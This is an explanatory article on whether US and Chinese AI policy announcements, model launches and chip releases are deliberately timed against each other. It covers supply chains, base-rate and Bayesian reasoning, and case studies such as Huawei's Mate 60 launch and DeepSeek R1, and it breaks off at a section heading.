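# US and Chinese AI announcements, the idea of a technological race, and self-sufficiency in AI supply chains

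## The actors, the announcements and the AI supply chain

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and officials and companies in the two countries often make important announcements within days of each other. On 23 July 2025 the White House published a national AI plan with the stated aim of "winning the AI race". Three days later a conference in Shanghai published a Chinese counterpart, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs put the full text online. The American officials treated China as an adversary, while the Chinese text does not mention the United States or any other country. *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership?*, published by the American law and policy site Just Security, treated the two plans as competing roadmaps in a race for supremacy.

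China published its thirteen-point international plan three days after the White House published its own plan. Drafting such a plan takes longer than that, so the Chinese work must have begun well before the American plan came out. China could still have chosen the release date, or sharpened the wording, with the American plan in mind. The dates alone can't settle this, so it helps to know who makes such announcements, how much control they have over the timing, and what the two countries are competing to build.

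### Who makes the announcements

The White House sets American AI policy. President Trump ordered the July 2025 plan in January of that year and gave his staff 180 days to produce it, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Three officials wrote it: Michael Kratsios, who ran the White House science office; David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. Such a plan is less binding than its tone suggests. *China's New AI Plan*, a ChinaTalk newsletter article comparing the two governments' approaches, describes it as a list of recommendations that the White House must still negotiate with other agencies.

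The Commerce Department has stronger powers because it administers export controls, which require a government licence to sell listed goods or technology abroad. It also houses the government's AI testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The centre is formally independent, but according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

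OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the leading American models, and Nvidia designs AI chips. These companies answer to their own investors and compete with each other, so they often launch products with an American rival in mind.

In China, the most senior body announcing AI policy is the State Council, which heads the state administration. ChinaTalk describes it as the coordinating body for 26 ministries and 31 province-level governments, one step below the Communist Party's Politburo. When it issued its AI plan on 28 August 2025, it put the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning ministry, in charge of coordination. Provincial officials study such plans for hints about what will please the leadership, so a State Council plan has a reach that an American plan lacks.

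Ministries also make their own announcements, often at the World AI Conference, held in Shanghai each July. On 17 July 2026 the planning commission and other departments released a plan for international AI cooperation there, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that a plan on AI ethics was released at the conference the same day, under the guidance of the industry ministry. Because the July 2025 plan also came out through the conference, Just Security's second comparison, *The AI Action Plans*, treats it as a sign of where Chinese policy was heading, with less direct force than the White House document.

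The Chinese companies that matter most here are Huawei, which designs AI chips, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which develop models.

### How far governments control release dates

In its July 2025 plan, the White House said that whether and how to release a model was "fundamentally up to the developer", but a year later that was hard to reconcile with events.

The change began with a voluntary scheme, which President Trump set up on 2 June 2026 by signing an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). A developer may give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to qualify, based on classified tests of their hacking and cyber-defence abilities. The president added that the scheme does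 not authorise compulsory licensing or advance clearance for new models.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, only days after their launch, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export control powers of this kind. On 26 June OpenAI, at the administration's request, limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers the administration had approved, but said it did not want this to become "the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Mythos 5 returned to a small group of users the same day. Fable 5 returned worldwide about two weeks after the ban (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

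Participation is voluntary, but developers have now seen what else the government can do. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), the law firm Skadden advised developers to consider whether their release timetables should allow for the 30-day period. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials had begun to decide which organisations got early access, while a White House official denied that the government approves releases.

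Outsiders can't easily check the details of the Trump administration's AI testing framework. The administration had finished them by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but Forlini (2026) wrote in *Fortune* the next day that it had no plans to publish them. The administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

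These powers let American officials delay a release and choose who gets it first, but they aren't evidence that officials time launches to answer China. If anything, the officials slow American companies down. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University, told reporters that if the administration really wanted to beat China, the move against Fable 5 was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do".

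The Chinese government has a more settled place in the process, because it vets models before companies deploy them. Just Security describes a check for alignment with "core socialist values", which leads models to refuse questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square killings. An official who must clear a model can hold it up. (That is still some way from choosing the launch day.)

In October 2026 the Chinese government also proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models and computing clusters. Within days Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account with ties to the state broadcaster CCTV, announced that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, were free to take their models abroad. Press accounts differ on what the two firms had obtained. *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports state approval, while *China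 won’t stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports a completed registration. The difference matters because officials can refuse an approval, while a registration may be little more than paperwork.

According to Yuyuan Tantian, the proposal would still let foreigners use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and the controls would apply when a company transfers the underlying technology or installs it on servers overseas. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the account as saying that companies could carry on with their commercial plans "as usual".

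Some of the clearest effects on Chinese release dates come from American policy. DeepSeek delayed a model in 2025 after struggling to replace Nvidia's chips with Huawei's, which Just Security cites as proof that American controls still constrained China in the short term. In November 2026, new American rules on the use of overseas data centres were delaying flagship Chinese models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). The newspaper also blamed new barriers that OpenAI and Anthropic had put up against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. A Chinese model released in the same week as an American one may therefore have been planned for months earlier.

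### Four kinds of announcement

It makes a difference what sort of thing each side has announced, because some dates are much easier to move than others.

A policy plan is a government's statement of aims and intended measures. Officials spend months preparing it, and other governments can usually anticipate its release. Officials often time it to an outside deadline or event, such as the 180-day limit on the American plan or the opening of the Shanghai conference.

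Trade restrictions change what may cross a border and who may receive it. Governments can impose and lift them very quickly. Officials imposed the controls on Fable 5 within days of its launch and lifted them about two weeks later. This category also includes relaxations. In 2025, for example, the American government let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip for the Chinese market. Chinese authorities then alleged that the chip had tracking and remote shutdown features and discouraged companies from using it. These actions show the reaction directly, so there is no need to infer it from the timing.

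In a model release, a company makes a trained model available, either as an online service or as a file to download. The rough timing depends on months of work, but a company with a finished model can easily adjust the exact day, holding the model back for a week or bringing the launch forward a little.

Chip launches are the announcements least closely tied to when a product becomes available. A new processor takes years to design and test, and a company may present it long before customers can buy it in quantity. A launch date therefore reflects marketing more than what the factories can deliver.

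### From minerals to a working model

Behind every model release stands a supply chain that no country controls from end to end.

It starts with minerals. Chipmakers need extremely pure silicon and smaller amounts of metals such as gallium and germanium, and many of their machines contain rare earths. China leads at this step, mainly because it refines so much of the world's supply. (Having the ore in the ground counts for less.)

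The next stage is chip design. Engineers work out how to arrange billions of microscopic switches, called transistors, and record the design in a set of files. The United States leads this stage. Nvidia's designs dominate the training of large models, and American companies also supply much of the software that chip designers use. Huawei is the best-known Chinese designer of AI chips.

Lithography turns those files into patterns on a silicon disc, or wafer. A machine projects a pattern of light onto the wafer's light-sensitive coating, chemicals wash away part of the coating, and the factory etches the pattern into the material beneath. The factory repeats this for dozens of layers, aligning each to within a few billionths of a metre. Light of a shorter wavelength can draw finer lines. ASML, a company in the Netherlands, supplies the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light,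 so neither the US nor China leads at this step.

Lithography is one part of fabrication, the process of making a chip, which involves hundreds of steps and takes months. A foundry is a company that fabricates chips designed by other firms. Nvidia relies on foundries, especially TSMC in Taiwan, which made 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips in 2025, according to Just Security. China claims Taiwan as its own territory.

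High-bandwidth memory (HBM) reduces the time a fast processor spends waiting for data, which would otherwise leave much of its speed unused. Manufacturers stack memory chips, connect them vertically and place the stack right beside the processor, so that far more data can move at once. South Korea leads in HBM through SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron is the other large supplier.

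The package of a simple chip is mostly a protective case with electrical contacts, but packaging an AI chip requires precisely mounting the processor and several HBM stacks on a shared base with very fine wiring. Taiwan leads in this step too, through TSMC. If packaging capacity or HBM runs short, a company can have good processors that it can't turn into finished AI chips.

Finished chips go into data centres, which connect them by the thousand and supply power and cooling. The White House claims on its *AI Action Plan* page that the United States leads in data centre construction, computing hardware performance and models. That is fair, although factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of the critical parts of the hardware that American companies design. China has far more electricity generating capacity than the United States, and the White House used that fact in its plan to argue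 for faster building at home.

The United States also leads in the software that researchers use to run programs on this equipment, largely through CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. Engineers have to rewrite or translate code tuned for CUDA before it runs well on a Huawei chip, so changing suppliers takes time even when replacement chips are available.

It is much less clear which country leads in training data, the text, images, computer code and other records from which a model learns. ChinaTalk reports that China's State Council claims a "data-rich advantage" and wants to expand the country's data-labelling industry, while the White House plans "world-class datasets" of its own. Both governments are promoting their own prospects, and there is no agreed measure for ranking the two countries. Distillation further complicates the comparison because it uses the outputs of American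 models as training data for Chinese ones.

The last product in the chain is the model. During training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model gives good answers. Anyone with the file of weights and enough computing power can run the model. The United States leads in the most capable models, most of which companies keep on their own servers. Chinese developers have a comparative advantage in cheaper open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Customs officers can stop a lithography machine at a port, but once a company has published a model's weights, copies spread easily and nobody can recall them, so a government can only control them by requiring a licence before release.

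## How two announcements can be linked

Experts disagree about whether it was a coincidence that the US and Chinese plans of July 2025 came out three days apart. In the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, Graham Brookie, who heads the think tank's technology programmes, wrote that the timing was "no coincidence", while Mok (2025), in *The US Aims to Win the AI Race*, thought it "may be coincidental". Neither gave a reason. The word "coincidence" also doesn't help much, because chance is only one of at least five ways two announcements can come out close together.

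### Five explanations

The simplest explanation is chance. Each side picks its date for its own reasons, and the dates happen to fall close together.

Two announcements can come out at about the same time because they share a cause, without either being a response to the other. The cause might be a conference that both sides attend, or a newly published research method that lets laboratories in both countries finish similar models in the same month.

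In a reaction, one side acts because of what the other has just announced. For example, a government may retaliate against a new trade restriction.

A subtler link is deliberate timing, in which a company or government already has something ready, or nearly ready, to announce and moves the date to take attention away from a rival. It would have made the announcement anyway, so only the date is a response. The announcement can even come before the rival's if the company or government has found out or guessed when the rival plans to announce.

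Coordination means the two sides agree on the timing, as governments do when they publish statements together after a summit. This requires contact, which usually leaves some trace.

Journalists also use "coordinated" in another sense. Several Chinese developers released models in January 2025, and Lim (2025), in *DeepSeek isn’t China’s only new AI model*, reported that analysts saw "coordinated psyops" meant to counter American announcements of the week before. The coordination they had in mind was among Chinese firms, presumably under the direction of the Chinese state. If the state did direct them, that would be deliberate timing, with a government choosing the day instead of a company. It is clearer to keep "coordination" for arrangements between the two countries. (Lim also mentioned a duller possibility, that the firms wanted to finish before the Lunar New Year holiday. And one of the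 models had come out two weeks earlier, before the announcements it was supposedly countering.)

The five explanations predict different things about how an announcement came about:

| Explanation | When does someone pick the date? | Who picks it? | Does the text answer the rival? | Could the preparation fit in the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | At any time, without regard to the rival's date | Each side alone | No | Usually not |
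| Common cause | Once the shared deadline or event is known | Each side alone, or the organisers of the event | No, though both texts may mention the event | Usually not |
| Reaction | After the rival's announcement | The side that reacts | Usually | Yes, at least for the part that reacts |
| Deliberate timing | After learning or guessing the rival's date | The side that wants to upstage | Often not | Usually not, because the work was already under way |
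| Coordination | Before both announcements, in talks | Both sides together | The texts often match or mention each other | Usually not |

The best way to check whether one announcement is a reaction to another is to look at the time between them. If the work behind the second announcement must have taken longer than that, only late changes to the work can be a reaction to the first.

Chance and deliberate timing are much harder to tell apart, because in both cases the work was under way beforehand and the announcement may never mention the rival. It helps to know who had the final say on the date and when it was set, which a conference programme, press invitation or internal email may show. OpenAI released its Sol model widely in July 2026 after a delay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) attributed to consultations with the American government. Anyone who claims that OpenAI picked that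 week to embarrass a Chinese rival would have to explain how it controlled when those consultations ended.

### How often would pairs occur by chance?

Before looking for motives, it helps to work out the base rate, which is how often pairs of announcements would occur if neither side paid attention to the other.

Suppose that American developers make announcements on N days of the year, scattered at random. The chance that any particular day has one is N/365, so the chance that it has none is 1 − N/365. A Chinese announcement counts as paired if an American one falls on the same day, up to three days before or up to three days after, which makes a window of seven days. All seven are empty with probability (1 − N/365)^7, and so

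chance of a pair = 1 − (1 − N/365)^7

With 12 American announcement days a year, this is about 21%. With 40, it is about 56%, so more than half of Chinese announcements would fall close to an American one even if nobody was timing them.

Statisticians use the same reasoning in event coincidence analysis, which tests whether one kind of event tends to follow another. *Does Terrorism Trigger Online Hate Speech?* (Scharwächter and Müller, 2020) gives the chance of at least one event as 1 − (1 − p)^(Δ+1), where p is the daily chance of an event and Δ is the number of days they look ahead. Looking three days ahead gives an exponent of four, but the exponent here is seven because either country may go first, so the three days before also count.

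The result then depends on N, which depends on what counts as an announcement. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), a finance study with AI usage data from January 2024 to April 2026, has a main calendar of 29 events, or about 12 a year if the calendar covers the same period. It lists another 36 releases from developers outside the biggest names. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) uses 47 major models and leaves out Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and Tencent, on the grounds that their releases for English-speaking audiences were less significant. *DeepSeek and Xiaomi Lead China's AI Push With 16 New Models* (Ishtiaque, 2026) cites a count by the newspaper Nikkei Asia of 16 models from leading Chinese firms in September 2026 alone. If firms released models at that rate for a year, each on a separate day, a pair would be practically certain.

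The main launch dates from January to November 2026 give a more concrete idea:

| Developer | Main model launches, January to November 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 Feb, 5 Mar, 23 Apr, 9 Jul, 3 Sep, 22 Sep, 29 Sep, 17 Nov |
| Anthropic | 5 Feb, 17 Feb, 16 Apr, 28 May, 9 Jun, 24 Jul, 1 Sep, 22 Sep, 28 Sep |
| Google | 2 Apr, 19 May, 21 Jul, 13 Aug, 2 Sep, 30 Sep, 28 Oct, 19 Nov |
| Alibaba | 26 Jan, 15 Feb, 1 Apr, 15 Apr, 20 May, 19 Jul |
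| DeepSeek | 24 Apr, 31 Jul, 13 Aug, 10 Sep |
| Moonshot | 27 Jan, 20 Apr, 16 Jun, 16 Jul, 23 Oct |
| Z.ai | 12 Feb, 7 Apr, 16 Jun, 14 Aug, 28 Aug, 23 Nov |

The three American companies launched models on 23 different days, a rate of about 25 a year. Adding Meta, Nvidia, SpaceX's AI division and a few smaller American developers raises the rate to about 35. So 12 is a reasonable N for someone who counts only the biggest launches, and 40 is not far off for the whole American industry. (The list is surely incomplete, and time zones blur some dates by a day.)

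The actual launch dates can be used instead of the formula. About 38% of the days in those eleven months fell within three days of a launch by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The four Chinese companies launched on 20 different days, so seven or eight of those days would be expected to fall that close by chance. Nine did, and chance would produce nine or more about one time in three. The Chinese company launched first in five of the nine cases and second in three, and the other launches were on the same day. If Chinese companies habitually responded to American launches, they would usually have launched second. One or two of the launches could easily have been deliberately timed, but this small sample gives no reason to think that Chinese firms generally time their launches around American ones.

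### When the dates are not independent

The formula assumes that the two calendars are independent and that each side's announcements are spread evenly over the year. Neither is quite true.

*Event coincidence analysis for quantifying statistical interrelationships between event time series* (Donges, Schleussner and colleagues, 2015) compared 3,468 floods with 1,152 epidemic outbreaks from 1950 to 2009 and found that about 20% of the outbreaks came within a month after a flood. But in the tropics, floods and many diseases both come with the rainy season. Donges and colleagues warned that some of the links they found over longer periods could come from unrelated events that share a season.

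AI announcements in China also vary with the season. According to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Rings in the Year of the Horse* (2026), Chinese companies treat the Lunar New Year as a launch deadline, because a release just before the holiday reaches people across the country while they are at home on their phones. By contrast, Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, called one week in early October "a bit quiet" because of the National Day holiday.

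Pairs are more common when both countries have their busy seasons at the same time. If each country made a dozen announcements in the same four months, the daily chance of an announcement during those months would be 12/120, and the chance of a pair would be about 52% instead of 21%. Pairs are less common when only one country bunches its announcements. The American launches on 1, 2 and 3 September 2026 together covered only nine days, whereas three well-separated launches would have covered 21.

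Companies rarely launch models at weekends, but this hardly affects the count because a seven-day window contains every day of the week once. It does make same-day pairs more common than the N/365 estimate.

Another difficulty is that a single model can have several dates. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and let people use it online the same day, but published the weights eleven days later. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends recording four dates for each model: the announcement, the start of online access, the release of the weights, and the point at which a particular user has it running. This is sound advice for anyone counting pairs, because a commentator who can choose between two unrelated dates has a 37% chance of finding a match at N = 12, and one with three dates has about a 50% chance. The date on which a model attracts wide attention can add another option.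 *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* gives DeepSeek's R1 model both a release date, 20 January 2025, and a date a week later, when American markets reacted. Someone looking for an American event close to R1 could use either.

### What a close pair is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine a base rate with a prior, which is how likely one thought an explanation was before seeing the evidence.

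If 20 of 100 Chinese announcements are timed to upstage an American one, the prior is 20%. If 90% of those 20 fall within three days of their target, and the rest miss because a launch slips, they produce 18 close pairs. The other 80 are timed independently of American announcements, but at N = 12 about 21% of them, or 16.7 on average, will be close by chance. Deliberate timing therefore accounts for 18 of 34.7 close pairs, or about 52%.

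At N = 40, the same 80 announcements produce 44.5 close pairs by chance. Deliberate timing then accounts for 18 of the 62.5 close pairs, or about 29%. If each of the 80 announcements instead has a 38% chance of forming a close pair, the rate calculated from the actual 2026 launch dates, deliberate timing accounts for 37%.

When an American and a Chinese announcement come close together, the timing is some evidence that they are linked, but it is weaker evidence when announcements are frequent. When American companies launched a model every month or so, a Chinese launch at about the same time as one of them was fairly good evidence of a link. Launches are now more frequent, so the same timing is weak evidence.

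These figures probably overstate the likelihood of deliberate timing, because the calculation treats the timing of all other announcements as coincidental. Announcements also fall close together when one is a reaction to the other or both have a common cause. If such cases made up 30 of the 100 and were close as often as the deliberate ones, the 52% would fall to about 32%.

The 20% prior is an assumption, and a reader who starts at 5% ends at about 18% in the N = 12 case. Other kinds of evidence can settle the matter, and Bayes' rule handles them in the same way. Suppose a document shows that the Chinese side had settled its date before anyone outside could have known the American one. If such a document is eight times as likely to exist when the timing was not deliberate as when it was, the 52% drops to about 12%. That is below the 20% prior, so this one document would outweigh the closeness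 of the two announcements.

### The pairs nobody writes about

Commentators notice pairs of announcements because they are close in time. When DeepSeek released a model on 10 September 2026, a week after OpenAI's launch on 3 September, the gap was too long to make a story. Near misses like this go unnoticed, and this selection bias makes readers who see only the close pairs think they are more common than they are.

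The damage is greatest when someone uses a striking pair as evidence that deliberate timing happens at all. With N = 12 and 20 Chinese launches a year, chance alone produces about four pairs on average and has a 99% chance of producing at least one, so an article that reports one pair is reporting something that was almost bound to happen. Widening the window after the fact makes the problem worse. If a gap of a week also counts as close, the base rate at N = 12 rises from 21% to 39%.

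The remedy is to set the time window and the list of announcements first, then count both hits and misses. Scharwächter and Müller did this with 17 terrorist attacks over three years. They counted how many came just before a spike in hateful posts and compared the total with the number expected by chance.

### Do firms in the same country collide as often?

Even a surplus of paired announcements would not prove that rivalry between states caused it, because companies also compete with each other for customers and headlines. The natural control is how often firms from the same country launch together.

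AI companies often make announcements at about the same time as their competitors. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both released models in what OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude* described as an announcement "timed to land at the exact same moment". On 22 September, they released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other (Nolan, 2026, *What AI slowdown?*). In China, DeepSeek, MiniMax and ByteDance all made announcements on 31 July (Liu, 2026, *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements*). When Chinese firms hurried to release models before the Lunar New Year in February 2026, Baptista of Reuters reported that many of them hoped to draw attention away from DeepSeek.

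About 17% of days between January and November 2026 fell within three days of an OpenAI launch. Anthropic launched models on nine days, four of which were that close to an OpenAI launch. The four Chinese companies launched models on 20 days, two of which were that close. In this rough comparison, OpenAI's American rival launched close to it proportionally far more often than its Chinese rivals did, which suggests that commercial competition is enough to produce close pairs.

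That comparison rests on small numbers, and three of the four collisions between OpenAI and Anthropic came in September, when both were releasing models unusually often. Firms in the same country also share holidays, conferences and journalists, so their launches would collide somewhat more often even if no firm tried to upstage another. A fairer control would account for these factors too, perhaps by comparing collisions between Chinese and American launches with collisions between American and European ones.

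Companies may also have reasons to avoid launching at the same time. *Racing to Release* (2026) studied modified versions of open models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Versions that came out later, or in a more crowded field, received fewer "likes" from users. This is a correlation among small projects, and a flagship launch may work differently. But if crowding reduces attention, a firm that doesn't want to upstage a rival should avoid its launch day, and accidental pairs should be rarer than the formula predicts.

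### How researchers have detected deliberate timing

Political scientists have better evidence about timing than researchers who study AI launches, because they have studied decisions whose dates a government fully controls. In *Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics*, Djourelova and Durante (2021) examined four decades of US presidential executive orders. They explained in a VoxEU article that the White House has complete discretion over when to issue these orders. They found that presidents were more likely to sign an order on the eve of a day when other big stories dominated the news.

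The pattern appeared only under divided government, when Congress was more likely to criticise the president's orders. This makes the finding much more convincing, because if busy periods for news just happened to be busy periods for paperwork, the pattern should appear whoever controlled Congress. Presidents seem to have timed their orders deliberately.

The governments in the study were trying to avoid attention, whereas a company that upstages a rival is trying to attract it. The study shows that governments sometimes time their actions around the news, but it doesn't show that China or the United States does this with AI announcements.

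The same approach could work for AI announcements. A firm can plan to upstage an event only if it knows or guesses when the event will happen. If Chinese firms were timing launches against American ones, their launches should cluster around events the Americans had advertised, such as developer conferences, and not around surprise releases. If the timing were only chance, it would make no difference whether the date had been advertised.

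## The best-known paired announcements examined

A single pair of announcements is too small a sample for statistics, so a judgement about its timing has to rest on who set the two dates and what they knew at the time. Commentators discuss six episodes most often. The oldest, which involves a phone, is also the most likely to have been timed deliberately.

### The Mate 60 Pro and Gina Raimondo's visit

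Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro smartphone on 29 August 2023, while Gina Raimondo, the US Commerce Secretary, was visiting China. Her department ran the export controls that had cut Huawei off from advanced chips, but the phone contained one. According to *Why U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is calling Huawei’s new phone* (Lim, 2023), a teardown found a Chinese processor of the 7-nanometre generation, a few generations behind the best from Taiwan and South Korea. Huawei uses the same Chinese manufacturing methods for its AI chips, so people in both countries read the launch as news about the wider technological contest.

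There is good evidence that Huawei changed the date. *Netizens excited over Huawei's latest Mate60 series* (Global Times, 2023) cites industry observers who said the company had planned to present the phones at its autumn event in mid-to-late September. Instead, Huawei opened orders without warning on a Tuesday, and the phones sold out within an hour. The deliberate-timing explanation predicts that a company would release a finished product early, as Huawei did by two weeks or more, but the change of date doesn't show whose attention Huawei wanted.

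The same observers suggested Apple, which was expected to show its new iPhone on 12 September. Any day before the 12th would have served that purpose, though. The Commerce Department announced Raimondo's trip on 22 August, and she was in China from the 27th to the 30th. From the announcement of the trip to the eve of Apple's event there were 15 working days, three of them during the visit. If Huawei was thinking only of Apple, it had about a one in five chance of hitting the visit. If it was thinking of Raimondo, it would have hit the visit almost every time. So the date is about five times as likely on the second theory, which is enough to raise a prior of 20% to about 56%. (Huawei offered a reason of its own, that it had just shipped its 100 millionth Mate phone. A company can celebrate a milestone like that on more or less any day it likes.)

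It is harder to say whether the Chinese government influenced the date. ChinaTalk's *Huawei's Breakthrough* (2023) quotes Bill Bishop, who writes a newsletter on China, calling the launch an "orchestrated snub", and agrees with him. It argues that Chinese officials care a great deal about the atmosphere around diplomatic visits, so state media would never have celebrated the phone if Beijing had disapproved. The celebration is evidence that officials liked the result, but only weak evidence that they arranged it, because officials who had learned of the launch from the news would have had the same reasons to celebrate.

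ChinaTalk also considers the possibility that Huawei picked the date to influence the government in Beijing rather than Raimondo. China was setting up a new $40 billion state fund for the chip industry, and Huawei and its manufacturer, SMIC, wanted the government to keep paying for the most advanced production. A launch that made headlines would help their case.

Huawei was also taking a risk. When SMIC first made 7-nanometre chips, it tried to keep them quiet, and according to ChinaTalk, press reports about them in the summer of 2022 helped push through the American export controls that October. A company acting alone had good reason not to provoke the American official in charge of those controls. This makes it more plausible that Chinese officials gave Huawei some encouragement, although ChinaTalk cites no document or witness showing that they did.

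Raimondo was "upset" by the timing, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the business technology site Verdict. Asked about this on 20 September, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that the launch date was Huawei's "own decision". The ministry had an obvious interest in saying so. Even if true, the statement means only that the state did not choose the date, and Huawei could still have intended a snub.

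Huawei's launch of the Mate 60 in 2023 reminded some Chinese internet users of January 2011, when the Chinese air force made the first test flight of its J-20 stealth fighter while Robert Gates, then US Defence Secretary, was in Beijing. Gates asked President Hu Jintao about the flight that same day. Hu told him that it had nothing to do with the visit, and the Americans in the room came away thinking that Hu hadn't known about it. The case is usually cited to show that China times such events deliberately, and perhaps China does. But if the Americans were right about Hu, one part of the Chinese state embarrassed a guest without telling the president, and it is hard to say what "China" intended. Something similar may have happened with the Mate 60. The best explanation of the launch's timing is that Huawei chose it deliberately, but the state's part in it remains unproven.

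### DeepSeek R1, the inauguration and Stargate

On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. The next day, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over about four years.

In *DeepSeek has blown the AI competition wide open*, a comment piece for *The Independent*, Sheffield wrote that the release of R1 on the day of Trump's inauguration "cannot have been a coincidence". She called the date a stroke of genius on China's part, pointing out that the leaders of the American technology industry were lined up behind Trump as he took the oath. The piece has no information on who at DeepSeek chose the date, or why. It also relies heavily on the collapse in American technology shares, which came a week later.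 R1 took very little attention away from Trump during the inauguration itself.

DeepSeek could have timed the model's release for the inauguration, because the US constitution fixes the date. The model was also close to ready. DeepSeek had shown a preview in November 2024, so in January it only had to choose the exact day.

But the Lunar New Year, the usual target for Chinese launches, fell on 29 January in 2025. A company that wanted to release a model in the last two weeks before the holiday had about ten working days to choose from. Two of them were 20 January, the day of Trump's inauguration, and 21 January, so the release would have fallen on one of those days about one time in five even if the company had ignored the inauguration.

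Moonshot also released its Kimi 1.5 model on 20 January. In *两个广东人的五次撞车，撞出最强开源双雄的底气？*, an article for the Chinese news site ifeng about "collisions" between the two companies, Dong Yuqing (2026) recalls that people felt sorry for Moonshot at the time because a stronger rival had overshadowed it. The shared date is a problem for the inauguration theory. If DeepSeek chose the day to spoil Trump's, Moonshot either had the same idea or chose it by accident. The holiday deadline would explain both launches.

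Transformer's *Unravelling the Stargate spin* noted that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang that week. The meeting is the best evidence of official interest, and it shows that the government knew about DeepSeek before most Americans did, but it is weak evidence that the government chose the release date.

Stargate could not have been an answer to R1, because preparing it took longer than the one day between the two announcements. Builders had broken ground at the first site, in Abilene, Texas, in June 2024. *The Washington Post*, quoted by Transformer, reported that the project "was in the works for months" before the November election. OpenAI said instead that a deal of this size came together only after the election, because investors were looking forward to a Trump administration. But even by OpenAI's account, the deal took shape before R1 appeared.

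The partners seem to have been in a hurry. A person close to the project told the *Financial Times* that they hadn't worked out its structure or secured the money. The simplest explanation is that it was the new president's first full day in office and he wanted something to announce, though the haste could also be read as a sign that the announcement was a reply.

Rivalry with China probably still helped to sell Stargate, but R1 had nothing to do with it. Transformer cites a report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had a long phone call with Trump on the Friday before the inauguration, three days before R1 came out. During the call, Trump was reportedly especially keen on building AI in the United States instead of China.

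The Lunar New Year holiday probably explains the timing of both R1 and Kimi 1.5. R1 and Stargate were announced a day apart by chance, since neither company had much way of knowing the other's date. R1's release on the day of the inauguration was probably chance too, but of the three conclusions, this is the one that a single candid interview with someone at DeepSeek could change.

### The two action plans of July 2025

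Trump signed the order for the American plan on 23 January 2025, so the 180-day limit ran out on 22 July, and the plan came out one day late. The American date therefore has a complete explanation that doesn't involve China. (The White House might also have liked the idea of getting in ahead of Shanghai, but there is no need to suppose so.)

Chinese Premier Li Qiang announced the plan at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July. *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), from ANSI, the body that coordinates American technical standards, describes the plan as practical steps for carrying out an initiative President Xi Jinping launched in October 2023. China also proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation the same day.

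A late change to the wording would have been easy, though. Mok points out that the American plan runs to 28 pages, plus three executive orders, while the Chinese one would fit on two or three. A couple of officials could revise such a short text in an afternoon. So it's quite possible that someone in Beijing read the American plan on 24 July and made the Chinese one sound a little more generous by contrast. The wording would then be partly a reaction to the American plan, but this wouldn't explain the date of the Chinese announcement.

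The date depends on the conference, which opened on 6 July in 2023 and 4 July in 2024 but moved to the end of the month in 2025. Anyone could have worked out the American deadline from January onwards, so a suspicious reader might wonder whether the organisers moved the conference to come after the American announcement.

I don't find this very likely, for what it's worth, would be the reaction of most people who have organised a trade fair.

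The conference's organizers have to book the halls and sign up hundreds of exhibitors months ahead, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure that the White House would meet its own deadline for the American plan. The conference also opened in the second half of July in 2026, when there was no American plan to follow. If the opening day were equally likely to be any day in July, it would fall within three days of the American plan about 23% of the time.

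The two commentators who disagreed about whether the timing was deliberate don't say when the organisers set the 2025 dates, which would more or less settle the question. In the Atlantic Council collection, Graham Brookie says that both plans targeted the same global audience, then rules out coincidence. A shared audience is a motive for deliberate timing, but it isn't evidence that anyone acted on it. Mok, who allowed for coincidence, has the stronger argument about the dates.

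### The affiliates rule and the rare-earth controls

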